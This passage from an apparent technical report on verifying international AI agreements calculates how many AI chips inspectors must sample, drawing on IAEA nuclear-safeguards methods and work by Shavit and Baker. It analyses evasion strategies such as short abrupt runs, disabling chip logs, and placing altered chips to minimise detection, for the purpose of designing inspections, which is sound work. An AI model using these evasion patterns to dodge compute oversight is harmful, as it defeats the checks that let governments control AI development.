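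Cochran, of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, thinks the goals are far too lax. The group had estimated that a state with moderate skill could build a 20-kiloton weapon from 3.5 kg of plutonium, so it had proposed cutting the quantities for weapon-usable material by a factor of about eight. Cochran accepts the estimate that a state could turn metal into weapon parts in 7–10 days, since Los Alamos seems to have made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. With a one-month detection goal, a state could then finish the parts about three weeks before anyone noticed. Cochran thinks inspecting every ten days would hardly help, because diplomats could not stop a weapon programme in that time, so he argues that states without nuclear weapons should not hold weapon-usable material at all. He adds that inspections were less frequent than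 the goals implied, because money was short and member states resisted.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2017) later objected to a lack of openness, pointing out that the IAEA's guidelines still require inspectors to meet quantity and timeliness goals, but that its yearly report no longer shows whether they did.

The significant quantities called "provisional" in the early 1980s account are still in the 2022 glossary. If negotiators accept a rough number for chips to get an agreement signed, that number will probably last too.

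### From a limit on training to a number of chips

Suppose an agreement bans unapproved training runs above a certain size. If H is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, a the number that one chip performs in a day, and T the length of the run in days, the cheater needs at least

M = H / (aT)

chips. Shavit uses this formula and credits an H100 with 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, which comes to 8.64 × 10^19 a day.

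Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. That is 5.8 million H100-days (one H100-day is one H100 working at full speed for a day). A cheater would need about 58,000 H100s to finish such a run in 100 days, or about 16,000 to finish it in a year. A run ten times larger would need ten times as many, or about 160,000 for a year.

The formula gives the number of chips in use, which equals the number of altered chips only if the cheater has to alter every chip it uses, by moving it off the site or disabling its log. A cheater that already owned 10,000 unregistered H100s could do the year-long run by altering 6,000 registered ones, so inspectors who suspect a hidden stock should subtract its size from M.

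Shavit assumes that chips run at full speed, but in real training runs they never do, because they wait for memory and for results from other chips. Large runs commonly achieve roughly 30% to 50% of the theoretical peak. At 40%, the Grok 4-sized run takes 145,000 H100s for 100 days or 40,000 for a year. Assuming full speed is cautious because it gives the smallest M and so the largest sample.

A cheater might need fewer chips than that. An H100 performs 8-bit operations at twice its 16-bit speed, so a developer who managed to do most of the training in 8-bit arithmetic could finish in a year with about half as many chips, or 8,000. Newer chips also reduce the number. If they are three times as fast as an H100, a year-long run in 16-bit arithmetic takes about 5,300.

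### The 750-chip threshold in US export rules

The US government has already written a much lower threshold into law, for a different purpose. On 16 November 2026 its Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule on remote access to advanced chips. According to a summary in the National Law Review (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s, whether in one data centre or spread across several linked ones that share work.

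At full speed, 750 H100s would take 21 years to complete a run the size of Grok 4's. A low licensing threshold gives the government some extra licence applications to process, but an inspectorate that used the same figure as its violation threshold would have to do more physical checks. The next table assumes an installed base of 10 million H100s and a single round with a 95% detection probability, using the approximation n ≈ 3N/M.

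| What the inspectors want to catch | Altered chips (M) | Chips to check (n) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4-sized run in 100 days, at 40% of peak speed | 145,000 | 210 |
| Grok 4-sized run in 100 days, at full speed | 58,000 | 520 |
| Grok 4-sized run in a year, at 40% of peak speed | 40,000 | 750 |
| Grok 4-sized run in a year, at full speed | 16,000 | 1,900 |
| Chips equal to the US licence threshold | 750 | 40,000 |

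The first and fourth rows describe the same forbidden run, but their different assumptions about speed and duration change the sample size ninefold. A published sample size for "a large training run" is therefore hard to interpret without those assumptions. Moving from the year-long run at full speed to the licence threshold multiplies the sample size by another 21.

### Why a threshold counted in chips goes out of date

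A significant quantity of plutonium can stay at 8 kg for decades because the physics of a bomb does not change. Chips and training methods do. Putting M = H/(aT) into n ≈ 3N/M gives

n ≈ 3NaT / H.

N times a is the total computing capacity of the installed base, so for a fixed limit H, the sample grows as fast as that capacity, whether owners buy more chips or better ones. Epoch AI estimates that capacity grows 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, the 1,900 checks for the year-long run would become about 13,000 after two years.

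More efficient algorithms also increase the required sample. Developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with fewer operations, so a fixed H gradually allows more capable models. Baker suggests updating a computing threshold so that it continues to cover high-risk development. If the operations needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, H would have to drop from 5 × 10^26 to about 5.6 × 10^25 after two years, making the sample nine times as large. Combined with the growth in capacity, this would raise the number of checks from 1,900 to more than 100,000.

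If H rises as fast as total capacity, the sample stays the same size. Whether H should rise depends on what makes a model dangerous. Shavit thinks the training runs of greatest concern may be those near the frontier, meaning the largest anyone can do at the time. Raising H suits a treaty meant to stop one side from getting far ahead, or to give society time to adapt to new abilities. It suits a ban on a specific ability much less well, because a model that can help someone make a weapon is still dangerous after better models appear. By Shavit's figures, ten H100s could now perform all the operations used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, in a year, and no practical sample would find ten chips among millions.

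The formula does not cover other uses of chips, such as running finished models, adapting existing ones to new tasks, and testing ideas for future ones. Shavit acknowledges that adapting a large model can itself cause serious harm, and that once someone has trained a forbidden model, they can copy it undetectably and run it on consumer hardware, because running a model needs far less communication between chips than training it. Such work also divides easily into small jobs, so a cheater could spread it across a few chips in each of many buildings.

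For these uses, the quantity to limit is operations per day. If negotiators want to detect secret capacity equal to 1,000 H100s, M is 1,000 H100s, however long the cheater is willing to wait. The US export rule likewise sets its threshold in capacity, without mentioning a training run. Plausible limits on everyday use are small, so inspectors would need large samples.

### Many small rounds or a few large ones

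So far the time allowed has entered only through T, the length of the run. It also determines how often inspectors have to come. If one round has detection probability p, the chance that at least one of k rounds finds an altered chip is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Five rounds of inspection that each have a 50% chance of detecting a violation have a 97% chance of detecting it at least once. This assumes that the altered chips stay altered and that inspectors draw a new random sample from the whole list each time. Checking the same chips again would add almost nothing, and the calculation fails if the owner restores the chips before each visit. Detection chances from separate samples at one site combine in the same way. Bevill and colleagues combine chances of 2.6% and 8.8%, from two groups of uranium cylinders, into 11.2%.

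Splitting a sample into rounds requires almost no extra checks as long as each round covers a small part of the stock. The table assumes an installed base of 10 million chips, 16,000 of them altered, and a cheater who begins the day after a round, which is the worst moment for the inspectors.

| Schedule | Checks a year | Caught within 1 month | Within 3 months | Within 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
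| 1,871 chips once a year | 1,871 | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| 468 chips every quarter | 1,872 | 0% | 53% | 95% |
| 156 chips every month | 1,872 | 22% | 53% | 95% |
| 36 chips every week | 1,872 | 21% | 53% | 95% |
| 1,871 chips every month | 22,452 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The first four schedules need the same number of checks and reach the same 95% chance of detection by the end of the year. Schedules with more frequent visits have a good chance of catching the cheater while the run is still going on, and they leave owners less time in which they know that nobody will come. However, each extra visit adds to the cost of organising inspections. As the last row shows, reaching 95% within a month of the first alteration takes twelve times as much checking as reaching it within a year.

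Splitting an inspection into small rounds requires more checks when the sample is a large part of the stock, because later rounds can recheck the same chips. With only 10 altered chips among 100,000, one round of 25,886 checks gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. Twelve rounds need about 29,600 checks in total for the same chance, or 14% more.

Regular rounds also make it less important to know T. A cheater who spreads a run over a longer period uses fewer chips but faces more inspections. With monthly rounds of 156 checks, the Grok 4-sized run has about a 93% chance of discovery if it takes 100 days on 58,000 chips, and 95% if it takes a year on 16,000 or two years on 8,000. Shavit likewise finds that stretching the run improves the cheater's chance of escape by less than 5%. Inspectors can therefore set the number of checks per month from H alone, without guessing T.

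Shortening the run is the more dangerous strategy. An owner who diverts 500,000 H100s can finish in under twelve days, which could fall entirely between two monthly visits. If the chips are back in place by the next visit, checking that they are present won't reveal the diversion. Nuclear inspectors call the equivalent strategy abrupt diversion, as opposed to slowly accumulating small amounts. If inspectors instead checked 36 chips every week, at least one visit would fall during the run. That visit would have an 84% chance of finding an altered chip, because one chip in twenty would be altered.

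Finding the run in time to stop it is harder. Shavit notes that inspectors who want to intervene before a run reaches the limit can set H at a fraction of the forbidden size and sample on a rolling basis. But if inspectors discover a twelve-day run on day seven, five days remain for them to report it, governments to confer and someone to switch off the chips. Cochran's objection to the nuclear goals applies here too, and more frequent sampling cannot resolve it. To address this case, an agreement would need a way to halt suspicious activity at once, or a limit on how many connected chips one owner may hold.

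## What have published calculations for AI chips found?

Shavit (2023) calculated that inspectors would need 771 checks a year to have a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10^25 operations among 100,000 H100s. Baker (2023) calculated 58,000 to 580,000 checks a year for a world with 2.5 billion AI chips. Their formulas are almost the same, but their results differ widely because they assumed very different chip stocks and violations.

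### Shavit's formula

In Shavit's scheme, a sampled chip gives the owner away if its log holds a snapshot from the forbidden run, meaning a hash of the model weights that the firmware saved while the chip was working on it. His Equation 1 gives the number of chips to check in each round:

s ≥ [ln(1−p) / ln(1 − (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] × Tm/T

The symbols stand for the following quantities.

- H, a and T are again the size of the run in operations, the operations one chip performs in a day, and the length of the run in days.
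- Tm is the number of days between inspection rounds.
- C and s are Shavit's letters for the installed base N and the sample size n in one round.
- f is the average number of snapshots that a chip logs per day.
- p is again the detection probability.

Equation 1 is derived from the chance of missing a run. A run of H operations in T days needs at least H/(aT) chips, so a random draw lands on one of them with probability H/(aTC). The chip drawn must also hold a snapshot. The firmware takes snapshots at random moments, so the number on a chip follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of none in Tm days is e^(−f·Tm). Shavit assumes one snapshot every ten days on average and a round every 30 days, so a chip logs three per round on average, and 95% of chips log at least one. Multiplying H/(aTC) by 1−e^(−f·Tm) gives q, the chance that one check exposes the run. With s checks in each of T/Tm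 rounds, the chance that they all fail is (1−q)^(sT/Tm). Setting that to 1−p or less and solving for s gives the formula.

Shavit's Equation 1 is correct, but the appendix contains slips in the intermediate steps. It uses T instead of Tm in the snapshot chance and reverses the inequality at the end. It also gives the detection probability over k rounds as (1−m)^k, where m is the chance that one round misses. The correct expression is 1−m^k.

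### Checking the table by hand

Shavit uses the formula to calculate the number of checks per year, s × 365/Tm. The table below shows five of his six rows. The first two models existed in 2023, and PaLM was a 2022 Google language model. The last three rows are projections of what larger versions of Chinchilla would need.

| Training run | Operations | H100s to finish in a year | Checks a year, 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
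|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 10 | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10^24 | 82 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla, 280 billion weights | 9.9 × 10^24 | 314 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla, 1 trillion weights | 1.27 × 10^26 | 4,030 | – | 60 | 6,020 |
| Chinchilla, 10 trillion weights | 1.3 × 10^28 | 412,000 | – | – | 58 |

A dash means that the owner has too few chips to finish the run in a year.

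An H100 performs 8.64 × 10^19 operations in a day, so a run of 9.9 × 10^24 operations takes about 114,600 H100-days, or 314 H100s for a year. That is 0.314% of 100,000 chips, and multiplying by the 95% snapshot chance gives 0.2983%. Then ln(0.1) / ln(1 − 0.002983) is 770.8, which rounds up to the entry of 771. The same steps for the run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations give 59.01, which rounds up to 60.

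This calculation reproduces every entry in the table if the run lasts one year and the rounds are 30 days apart. Shavit's caption gives T as 30 days, which must be the time between rounds. It can't be the length of the run, because the table has an entry for an owner with 1,000 chips doing the third run, and finishing that run in 30 days would take about 3,800 H100s.

When the run uses only a small share of the chips, T cancels out of the yearly total. With Shavit's settings, the number of checks a year is then roughly

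885 × C / (H/a),

or 885 times the number of chips, divided by the run's size in H100-days. For 100,000 chips and 114,600 H100-days this gives 772. Each run therefore requires checking a nearly constant share of the stock per year, which is 0.77% for the third row and 24% for GPT-3.

The 90% chance of detection behind the figure of 771 applies only to runs that reach 2H operations. Shavit counts only snapshots that a chip takes after the run has passed H, because until then the owner could still have stopped within the rules, and a run that goes slightly over the limit leaves almost no such snapshots. Inspectors who want the same chance of catching a run of 10^25 operations must set H at half that size, which doubles the number of checks. Shavit thinks the gap may not matter much, since a model improves only slowly with extra computing. None of this affects missing or tampered chips, which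 fail the inspection whatever their logs contain.

The snapshot probability, on the other hand, is too low, because snapshots stay in the log. A chip that has worked on the run for 30 days holds a snapshot with 95% probability, but after 60 days the probability is 99.8%. The average over the twelve rounds of a year is 99.6%, which reduces the required checks from 771 to about 736. The correction matters more when rounds are more frequent. With weekly visits, Equation 1 gives 1,456 checks a year, although about 750 would be enough.

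The table also assumes that the whole run uses chips from the stock that inspectors sample. But a government could make several companies contribute a few chips each. Suppose a hundred companies own 100,000 chips each and together supply the 314 chips for the third run. Checking 771 chips at one of these companies has only about a 2% chance of exposing the run. Shavit proposes treating all owners as one, which means 77,200 checks across the 10 million chips. He expects this to be feasible only for the largest runs.

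### Two ways to dodge the sample

An owner who knows the formula might train for longer on fewer chips, so that each draw is less likely to pick one of them. Shavit finds that this lowers the detection probability by less than 5%, even if the training run takes a hundred times as long.

Suppose the run uses a share b of the owner's chips at its original length, and inspectors make s checks in that time, with s chosen so that the run's chance of escape, (1−b)^s, is 0.1. If the run takes k times as long, it uses a share of b/k, but the inspectors make ks checks before it ends. The chance of escape is then (1−b/k)^(ks). This rises with k, because (1−b/k)^k does, but it never exceeds e^(−bs).

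In the third row, where the owner uses 314 of 100,000 chips, the detection probability can fall from 90% to 89.96% at worst. If the run uses 20% of the stock, the largest share that Shavit considers, it can fall to 87.3%, a relative drop of 3%. The relative drop reaches 5% only when the run uses about 30% of the stock. It is larger when inspectors aim for a lower detection probability. If they aim for 50%, an owner using 20% of its chips can reduce the probability to about 46%, a relative drop of more than 7%.

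Shavit proves that the owner never benefits from the opposite strategy of using many more chips for a short time. At one snapshot every ten days, a chip that works on the run for a single day has a 90% chance of logging nothing, but many more chips are involved. For example, a run of 114,600 H100-days produces about 11,460 snapshots, however the owner divides up the work. If it takes 30 days on 3,820 chips, each chip logs three snapshots on average, and about 3,630 chips hold at least one. If it takes one day on 114,600 chips, nearly every snapshot is on a different chip, and about 10,900 chips hold at least one. A random check is then three times as likely to find the evidence.

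A shorter run is always easier to detect. A run of t days uses H/(at) chips, each with a chance of 1−e^(−ft) of holding a snapshot, so the chance that one check exposes the run is proportional to (1−e^(−ft))/t. That fraction is the average of f·e^(−fu) as u goes from 0 to t. Since f·e^(−fu) falls as u grows, the average falls as t grows.

Shavit's own proof obtains this result by showing that g(1−b^(1/g)) is at least 1−b, where b now stands for e^(−fT) and g is the factor by which the owner shortens the run. The printed proof starts at g = 0 instead of g = 1, and its derivative is missing a factor of ln b. The correct derivative is 1 − x + x·ln x, with x = b^(1/g), which is positive for every x between 0 and 1, so the result still holds.

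Both results are for chips whose logs have not been tampered with. If an owner switches off logging for a short run, the chips will hold no snapshots of that run, only traces of the tampering.

### Baker's 58,000 to 580,000 checks

Baker wanted to know whether inspecting chips would be a heavier burden than inspecting nuclear material. He assumed that a serious violation requires 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year. For comparison, he cites Google's use of about 6,000 chips for two months to train PaLM, which is only 1,000 chip-years. For the stock he took 2.5 billion chips, a figure he calls very conservative, because he wanted his conclusion to survive enormous growth. His formula for the number of checks a year is

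F × ln(1−p) / ln(1−M/N),

where F is the number of times a year that inspectors must repeat the sample. With M at 100,000, N at 2.5 billion, p at 90% and F at 1, it gives 57,564 checks, and with M at 10,000 it gives 575,645. Baker rounds these to 58,000 and 580,000.

Multiplying Shavit's formula (Equation 1) by 365/Tm converts checks per round into checks per year, which nearly gives Baker's formula. The factor Tm/T becomes 365/T, which is Baker's F and equals 1 for a one-year run. H/(aT) is the number of chips the run needs, so H/(aTC) is M/N. The remaining difference is the snapshot chance, which Baker drops by treating e^(−fT) as negligible. That is accurate for a chip that has worked on the run for a year. Equation 1 has Tm in the exponent instead, which makes the snapshot chance 95%, so Baker's formula gives 733 checks where Shavit's gives 771. Baker's formula is correct for missing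 or tampered chips.

Baker estimates that IAEA inspectors examine about 140,000 items in annual stocktakes, in addition to 25,000 seals. He concludes that, relative to the size of the world economy, the chip checks would be less than ten times the IAEA's workload and might be smaller than it. He warns that these are extremely rough approximations.

### What both calculations take for granted

Both formulas assume that chips are drawn with replacement, which makes little difference here. Even in the smallest case in Shavit's table, with 10 altered chips among 1,000 and ignoring snapshots, a single round without replacement takes 205 checks instead of 230. Splitting the checks into monthly rounds raises the total to about 227.

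Shavit also assumes that chips run at full speed. At a more realistic 40% of peak, the number of checks falls from 771 to 308. Baker's result does not depend on chip speed because he starts from a number of chips.

Assuming that every check gives the right answer makes both samples too small. The assumption is reasonable for checking serial numbers but much less so for detecting tampering. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a catalogue of verification methods, rates tampering checks as easy if the chips are already tamper-evident. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of hardware-based methods, Brundage and colleagues describe a top level of assurance that includes short-notice visits and destructive testing of sampled hardware, and consider it not yet feasible.

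Finally, both authors calculate as though every chip were on the list, although both propose separate measures to catch undeclared ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that a cheater will choose the route least likely to be discovered, so the whole system detects a violation about as often as its weakest part does. If inspectors had a 50% chance of noticing a hidden data centre, raising the detection probability on declared chips from 90% to 99% would achieve very little.

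### The same formulas with today's chips

It is unclear whether anyone has published a new sample size for inspecting chips since 2023. The surveys from 2025 and 2026 discuss how feasible inspections are, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes them as deployable now but labour-intensive. Meanwhile, the stock of AI chips had reached the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's estimate of chips sold, and roughly 31 million by mid-2026.

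Shavit's value for *a* fits these units well enough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists an H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which is about 10^15 16-bit operations a second. Most other chips also run at half the speed when the number of bits doubles.

The table shows the number of checks each formula gives for these stocks at the 90% detection probability that Shavit and Baker both used. The first two rows use Shavit's formula with a one-year run at full speed, 30-day rounds and one snapshot every ten days. The last two use Baker's. A 95% detection probability takes 30% more checks in every case.

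| Violation to detect | 10 million H100s | 20 million (end of 2025) | 31 million (mid-2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run of 9.9 × 10^24 operations | 77,200 | 154,000 | 239,000 |
| Run the size of Grok 4 (5 × 10^26) | 1,528 | 3,056 | 4,737 |
| Baker's larger violation, 100,000 chips | 230 | 460 | 713 |
| Baker's smaller violation, 10,000 chips | 2,302 | 4,605 | 7,137 |

Shavit also considered a future with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. He found that catching a run of 10^25 operations anywhere in the world would take about 232,000 checks a year, and judged that an inspectorate about the size of the IAEA's could manage this. Those chips would have the computing power of 30 million H100s, a total the world reached around the middle of 2026.

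Using the stock at the end of 2025 instead of Baker's 2.5 billion chips reduces the number of checks 125-fold, from between 58,000 and 580,000 to between 460 and 4,605. For now, this supports his conclusion that the burden would be manageable. His range for the size of the violation also still fits, since a year-long training run the size of Grok 4 needs 16,000 to 40,000 H100s, which is within that range. His figure of 2.5 billion chips may be less extreme than he thought. If total capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would pass 2.5 billion H100-equivalents soon after the end of 2030, although power supply or falling demand could slow growth well before then.

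Since 2023, the number of checks needed under a fixed limit of 10^25 operations has grown as fast as the world's computing capacity, but the number needed to catch the largest runs of the day has fallen. Shavit put the world's stock in 2022 at less than 2 million chips. If all of them had been H100s, catching a run the size of PaLM would have taken nearly 60,000 checks a year, against 3,000 to 5,000 for a run the size of Grok 4 today. The actual fall was smaller, because most chips in 2022 were older and slower than H100s, so fewer checks would have been needed then.

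The improvement may not continue. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest runs kept growing at that rate and capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the sample for a frontier run would halve every year. But in July 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released a year earlier, as the largest known run. Developers may have done larger runs without announcing them, but if they have not, the 3,056 checks needed for the stock at the end of 2025 would rise to about 7,900 a year later.

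A regulator responsible for a single developer would need far fewer checks. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, was using the equivalent of 615,000. Catching a run the size of Grok 4 would take 266 checks a year on OpenAI's chips and 93 on SpaceXAI's. For OpenAI, the number could be from 191 to 333, given the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate. Under a limit of 10^25 operations, OpenAI's chips would need about 13,500 checks.

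Treating the whole stock as H100s ignores that a cheater could use fewer, more powerful chips. A cheater that used only Google's seventh-generation TPUs, which Epoch AI counts as 2.3 H100s each, could finish the year-long Grok 4-sized run with about 6,900 chips instead of 15,900. Inspectors who gave each of 20 million physical chips the same chance of selection would then need about 7,000 checks instead of 3,056. They could remove this advantage by making a chip's chance of selection proportional to its computing power.

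## How should the sample be spread over racks, sites and countries?

The formulas so far assume that inspectors draw chips one at a time from a single list of the whole installed base. In practice, the chips are in racks, in buildings spread across different countries. Travelling to a site or opening a rack costs much more than testing one more chip in a rack that is already open, so inspectors will be tempted to test many chips from a few racks and sites. The cheater also decides where to put the altered chips.

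### Whole racks or single chips

Suppose a data centre has 1,400 racks of 72 chips, or 100,800 chips in all, and inspectors want a 95% chance of catching an owner who has altered 1% of them. The 1,008 altered chips would fill exactly 14 racks.

If the owner altered 14 whole racks, the inspectors have to open at least one of them to detect it. The formula for single chips also works for racks, and it gives a sample of 269 racks out of 1,400 for a 95% chance of detection. Testing every chip in those racks takes 19,368 tests, although one test per rack would be enough. Drawing 298 chips singly from the whole list gives the same 95% chance, and those chips would fall in about 269 different racks. Both methods open about the same number of racks because the inspectors succeed only by reaching one of the 14.

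Now suppose the owner altered one chip in each of 1,008 racks and left the other 392 alone. A rack opened at random then has a 72% chance of holding an altered chip. If the inspectors test every chip in three racks, they miss with probability 392/1,400 × 391/1,399 × 390/1,398, or 2.2%, so three open racks and 216 tests are enough. (If the altered chips lay scattered at random, more racks would hold none and the inspectors would need five.)

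The same three racks would expose the owner with 14 altered racks only 3% of the time.

| Design | Racks opened | Chips tested | Chance of detection, 14 whole racks altered | Chance of detection, one chip altered in each of 1,008 racks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every chip in 3 racks | 3 | 216 | 3% | 98% |
| Every chip in 269 racks | 269 | 19,368 | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 298 chips drawn from the whole list | about 269 | 298 | 95% | 95% |
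| One chip in each of 299 racks | 299 | 299 | 97% | 95% |
| Two chips in each of 269 racks | 269 | 538 | 95% | 99.6% |

Drawing single chips at random from the whole list works for both patterns and anything in between, because each test has a 1% chance of hitting an altered chip wherever the owner put them. Inspectors who want a simpler rule can open 299 racks at random and test one random chip in each. The chance of missing every altered chip is then at most 0.99^299, or just under 5%, for any pattern.

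If opening a rack costs as much as 50 tests, the 298 single chips cost the equivalent of about 13,700 tests and the three-rack design costs 366. Inspectors should still avoid the three-rack design unless they can rule out whole altered racks. They probably can't, because whole racks are the obvious thing to alter. Efficient training needs fast connections between chips, as Shavit points out, and a rack of 72 already has them. A seller would also find it easier to move a rack than to pull single chips out of a thousand of them. If opening a rack is expensive, though, it makes sense to test more chips in each open rack. Going from 298 single chips to two chips in each of 269 racks adds less than 2% to the cost and nearly closes the gap against an owner who spreads its alterations thinly.

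The number of racks to open depends on how many whole racks the violation threshold would fill. If an agreement set the threshold at 72 chips, a cheater could put all 72 in one rack, and inspectors would have to open 1,330 of the 1,400 racks. This is hardly a problem with the older eight-chip servers, because a sample of 298 chips from 12,500 servers would come from about 295 different servers.

Counting can replace some of the sampling. The IAEA manual lists item counting as a check that can cover the whole stock, and an inspector can count 1,400 racks from the aisles without opening any. The count would be certain to reveal 14 missing racks, so sampling would only have to detect racks that are in place but contain tampered chips or dummies.

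If inspectors mix quick and thorough tests, the pattern of removal that is hardest to detect can also lie between taking everything from a few places and taking a little from many. *Stochastic Model Simulation for Evaluation Of Spent Fuel Pond Inventory Verification Sampling* (Joyce, Annadevula and colleagues, 2021) models a pool of 2,500 used reactor fuel bundles with 96 fuel rods each. A state needs 384 rods for one significant quantity of plutonium. The inspectors make 25 measurements that can detect a single missing rod, 65 that detect when about 30% of the rods are gone, and 10 that detect only an empty bundle. The state has about a 15% chance of being caught if it empties four bundles, and a 98.5% chance if it takes one rod from each of 384 bundles. Its chance is lowest, at 13%, if it takes 28 rods from each of 14 bundles, which keeps each loss just under the 30% threshold.

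Chip inspectors who read many serial numbers but examine few chips for tampering would face the same problem, and could likewise plan for the pattern with the lowest detection probability. Joyce and colleagues also prove that the order of the measurements does not matter, so inspectors can do the quick checks first.

### The same fraction at every site

Suppose inspectors check the same fraction φ of the chips at every site. Each altered chip then escapes with probability of about 1−φ, wherever it is. If the cheater puts M₁ altered chips at one site and M₂ at another, all of them escape with probability

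(1−φ)^M₁ × (1−φ)^M₂ = (1−φ)^(M₁+M₂),

which depends only on the total. The cheater gains nothing by moving altered chips around or by dividing them up.

The table assumes that an owner has three sites, with 100,000, 30,000 and 10,000 chips, and that 1,000 of these chips are altered. The inspectors make 420 checks in both designs. Checking 0.3% of the chips at each site means 300, 90 and 30 checks.

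| Where the altered chips are | 0.3% of every site | 140 checks at every site |
|---|---|---|
| All at the largest site | 95.1% | 75.5% |
| All at the middle site | 95.3% | 99.1% |
| All at the smallest site | 95.8% | over 99.9% |
| 600, 300 and 100 | 95.1% | 97.4% |

Checking the same number of chips at every site leaves the largest site under-inspected, and a cheater would hide violations there. Stratified sampling means drawing a separate sample from each part of the stock, called a stratum. Here it adds almost no checks, because a single draw from the combined list of 140,000 chips would already need 418. If an owner has many tiny sites, a single draw is better, since rounding 0.3 of a chip up to one at each of a thousand sites would more than triple the number of checks.

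The IAEA manual demonstrates the result on a uranium fuel plant with seven strata, where a diverter wants 1,500 kg and may take it from any of them. In one example, the diverter takes 400 kg from one stratum, 1,000 kg from another and 100 kg from a third. The chances of escaping notice are 45%, 14% and 81% respectively, which would be poor protection for any one stratum alone. Multiplied together, they give a 4.9% chance of escaping notice in all three. Two other ways of dividing the theft give 4.4% and 4.3%, compared with a design value of 5%.

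The manual's sampling fractions are equal only for items of equal weight. Inspectors check 3.9% of the 20 kg containers but 1.0% of the 5 kg ones, because a diverter needs a quarter as many of the heavy containers. The same weighting suits chips of different computing power. If the threshold is 1,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors would check 0.30% of the chips at a site full of H100s and 0.69% at a site full of chips worth 2.3 H100s each.

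A site with mixed generations of chips should count as several strata. Norman, Krieger and Burr (2017), in *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans*, note that the IAEA's method assumes every item in a stratum holds the same mass, but real items vary. They model a diverter who empties as few items as possible. The equivalent for chips is a cheater who picks the newest ones while the inspectors plan for an average chip.

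Higher inspection costs in some strata, such as sites that are hard to reach, barely change the best sampling fractions. The IAEA manual reaches this result by treating the inspector and the diverter as opponents who each choose the best plan against the other. If inspectors sampled the expensive sites more lightly, a cheater would move its altered chips to them.

### Visiting only some of the sites

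Checking some chips at every site can be more effective than checking every chip at a few sites. Suppose there are 100 sites with 100,000 chips each, and all 1,000 altered chips are at one of them. Checking about 300 chips at every site takes about 30,000 checks and has a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. Checking every chip at 20 randomly chosen sites takes 2 million checks and has a 20% chance.

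No other way of choosing the 20 sites can do better against a cheater who understands the method. However the inspectors choose, the 100 sites have an average chance of 20% of being visited, so at least one has a chance of 20% or less, and the cheater can put its chips there. If the violation fits into one site, the detection probability therefore can't exceed the share of sites visited.

The cap on the chance of detection is higher when the violation needs several sites. If two of the 100 sites have altered chips, visiting 20 gives a 36% chance of reaching at least one of them, and if five do, the chance is 68%. But a small violation usually fits in one building, and all but the largest would fit in one of the biggest data centres, which now hold several hundred thousand H100-equivalents.

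Repeated visits also help. If inspectors visit 20 random sites each month and check 300 chips at each, the chance of detection is 19% per month and 92% over a year, provided the altered chips stay where they are. That takes 240 visits, whereas visiting every site once takes 100 and gives a 95% chance. But owners can't predict random visits, whereas under a rota that covers each site once a year, an owner knows after each inspection that it won't be inspected again until the next year. If owners ship the selected servers to a neutral place, as Shavit suggests, the cap no longer applies, because inspectors can sample from every site without visiting any.

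### Inspectors and cheaters as players in a game

Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides, suits inspections because a cheater reacts to the inspection plan, unlike accidental defects in a factory. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), written for RAND, starts from the concern that the inspected side may tamper with the population being sampled. The inspector may examine a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons from an assembly line under a production limit or earth tremors under a nuclear test ban.

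Ferguson and Melolidakis's *On the Inspection Game* describes the version of the game that later authors built on. An inspector has k inspections to use over n periods. A smuggler may act in one period, knows k, and sees each inspection as it happens. The inspector scores 1 for a catch and 0 if the smuggler acts unobserved.

Suppose an owner must cheat in one of three months and an inspector has one visit. Working backwards is easiest. If the inspector still has the visit when only the last month remains, using it is certain to catch the owner. With two months left, the inspector's chances of catching the owner are as follows.

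| | Owner cheats now | Owner waits |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits now | 1 | 0 |
| Inspector holds back | 0 | 1 |

The owner would wait if the inspector always visited now, and would cheat now if the inspector always held back. Tossing a coin gives the inspector a 1/2 chance of catching the owner whatever the owner does, and no other rule guarantees as much. With three months left, the table is the same except that if the inspector holds back and the owner waits, the chance of a catch is 1/2, because they then play the game just solved. If the inspector visits now with probability x, the chance of a catch is x when the owner cheats now and (1−x)/2 when it waits. These are equal at x = 1/3, which is also the value of the game.

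The inspector therefore visits in the first month with probability 1/3. If it has not yet visited, it does so in the second month with probability 1/2, and otherwise in the third. Each month has a 1/3 chance overall. With k visits in n periods the value is k/n, the same as the cap on visiting sites. Ferguson and Melolidakis connect this to a simultaneous game in which the inspector picks k of n days and the other side picks ℓ of them. Choosing uniformly at random is optimal for both sides, and the expected number of catches is kℓ/n.

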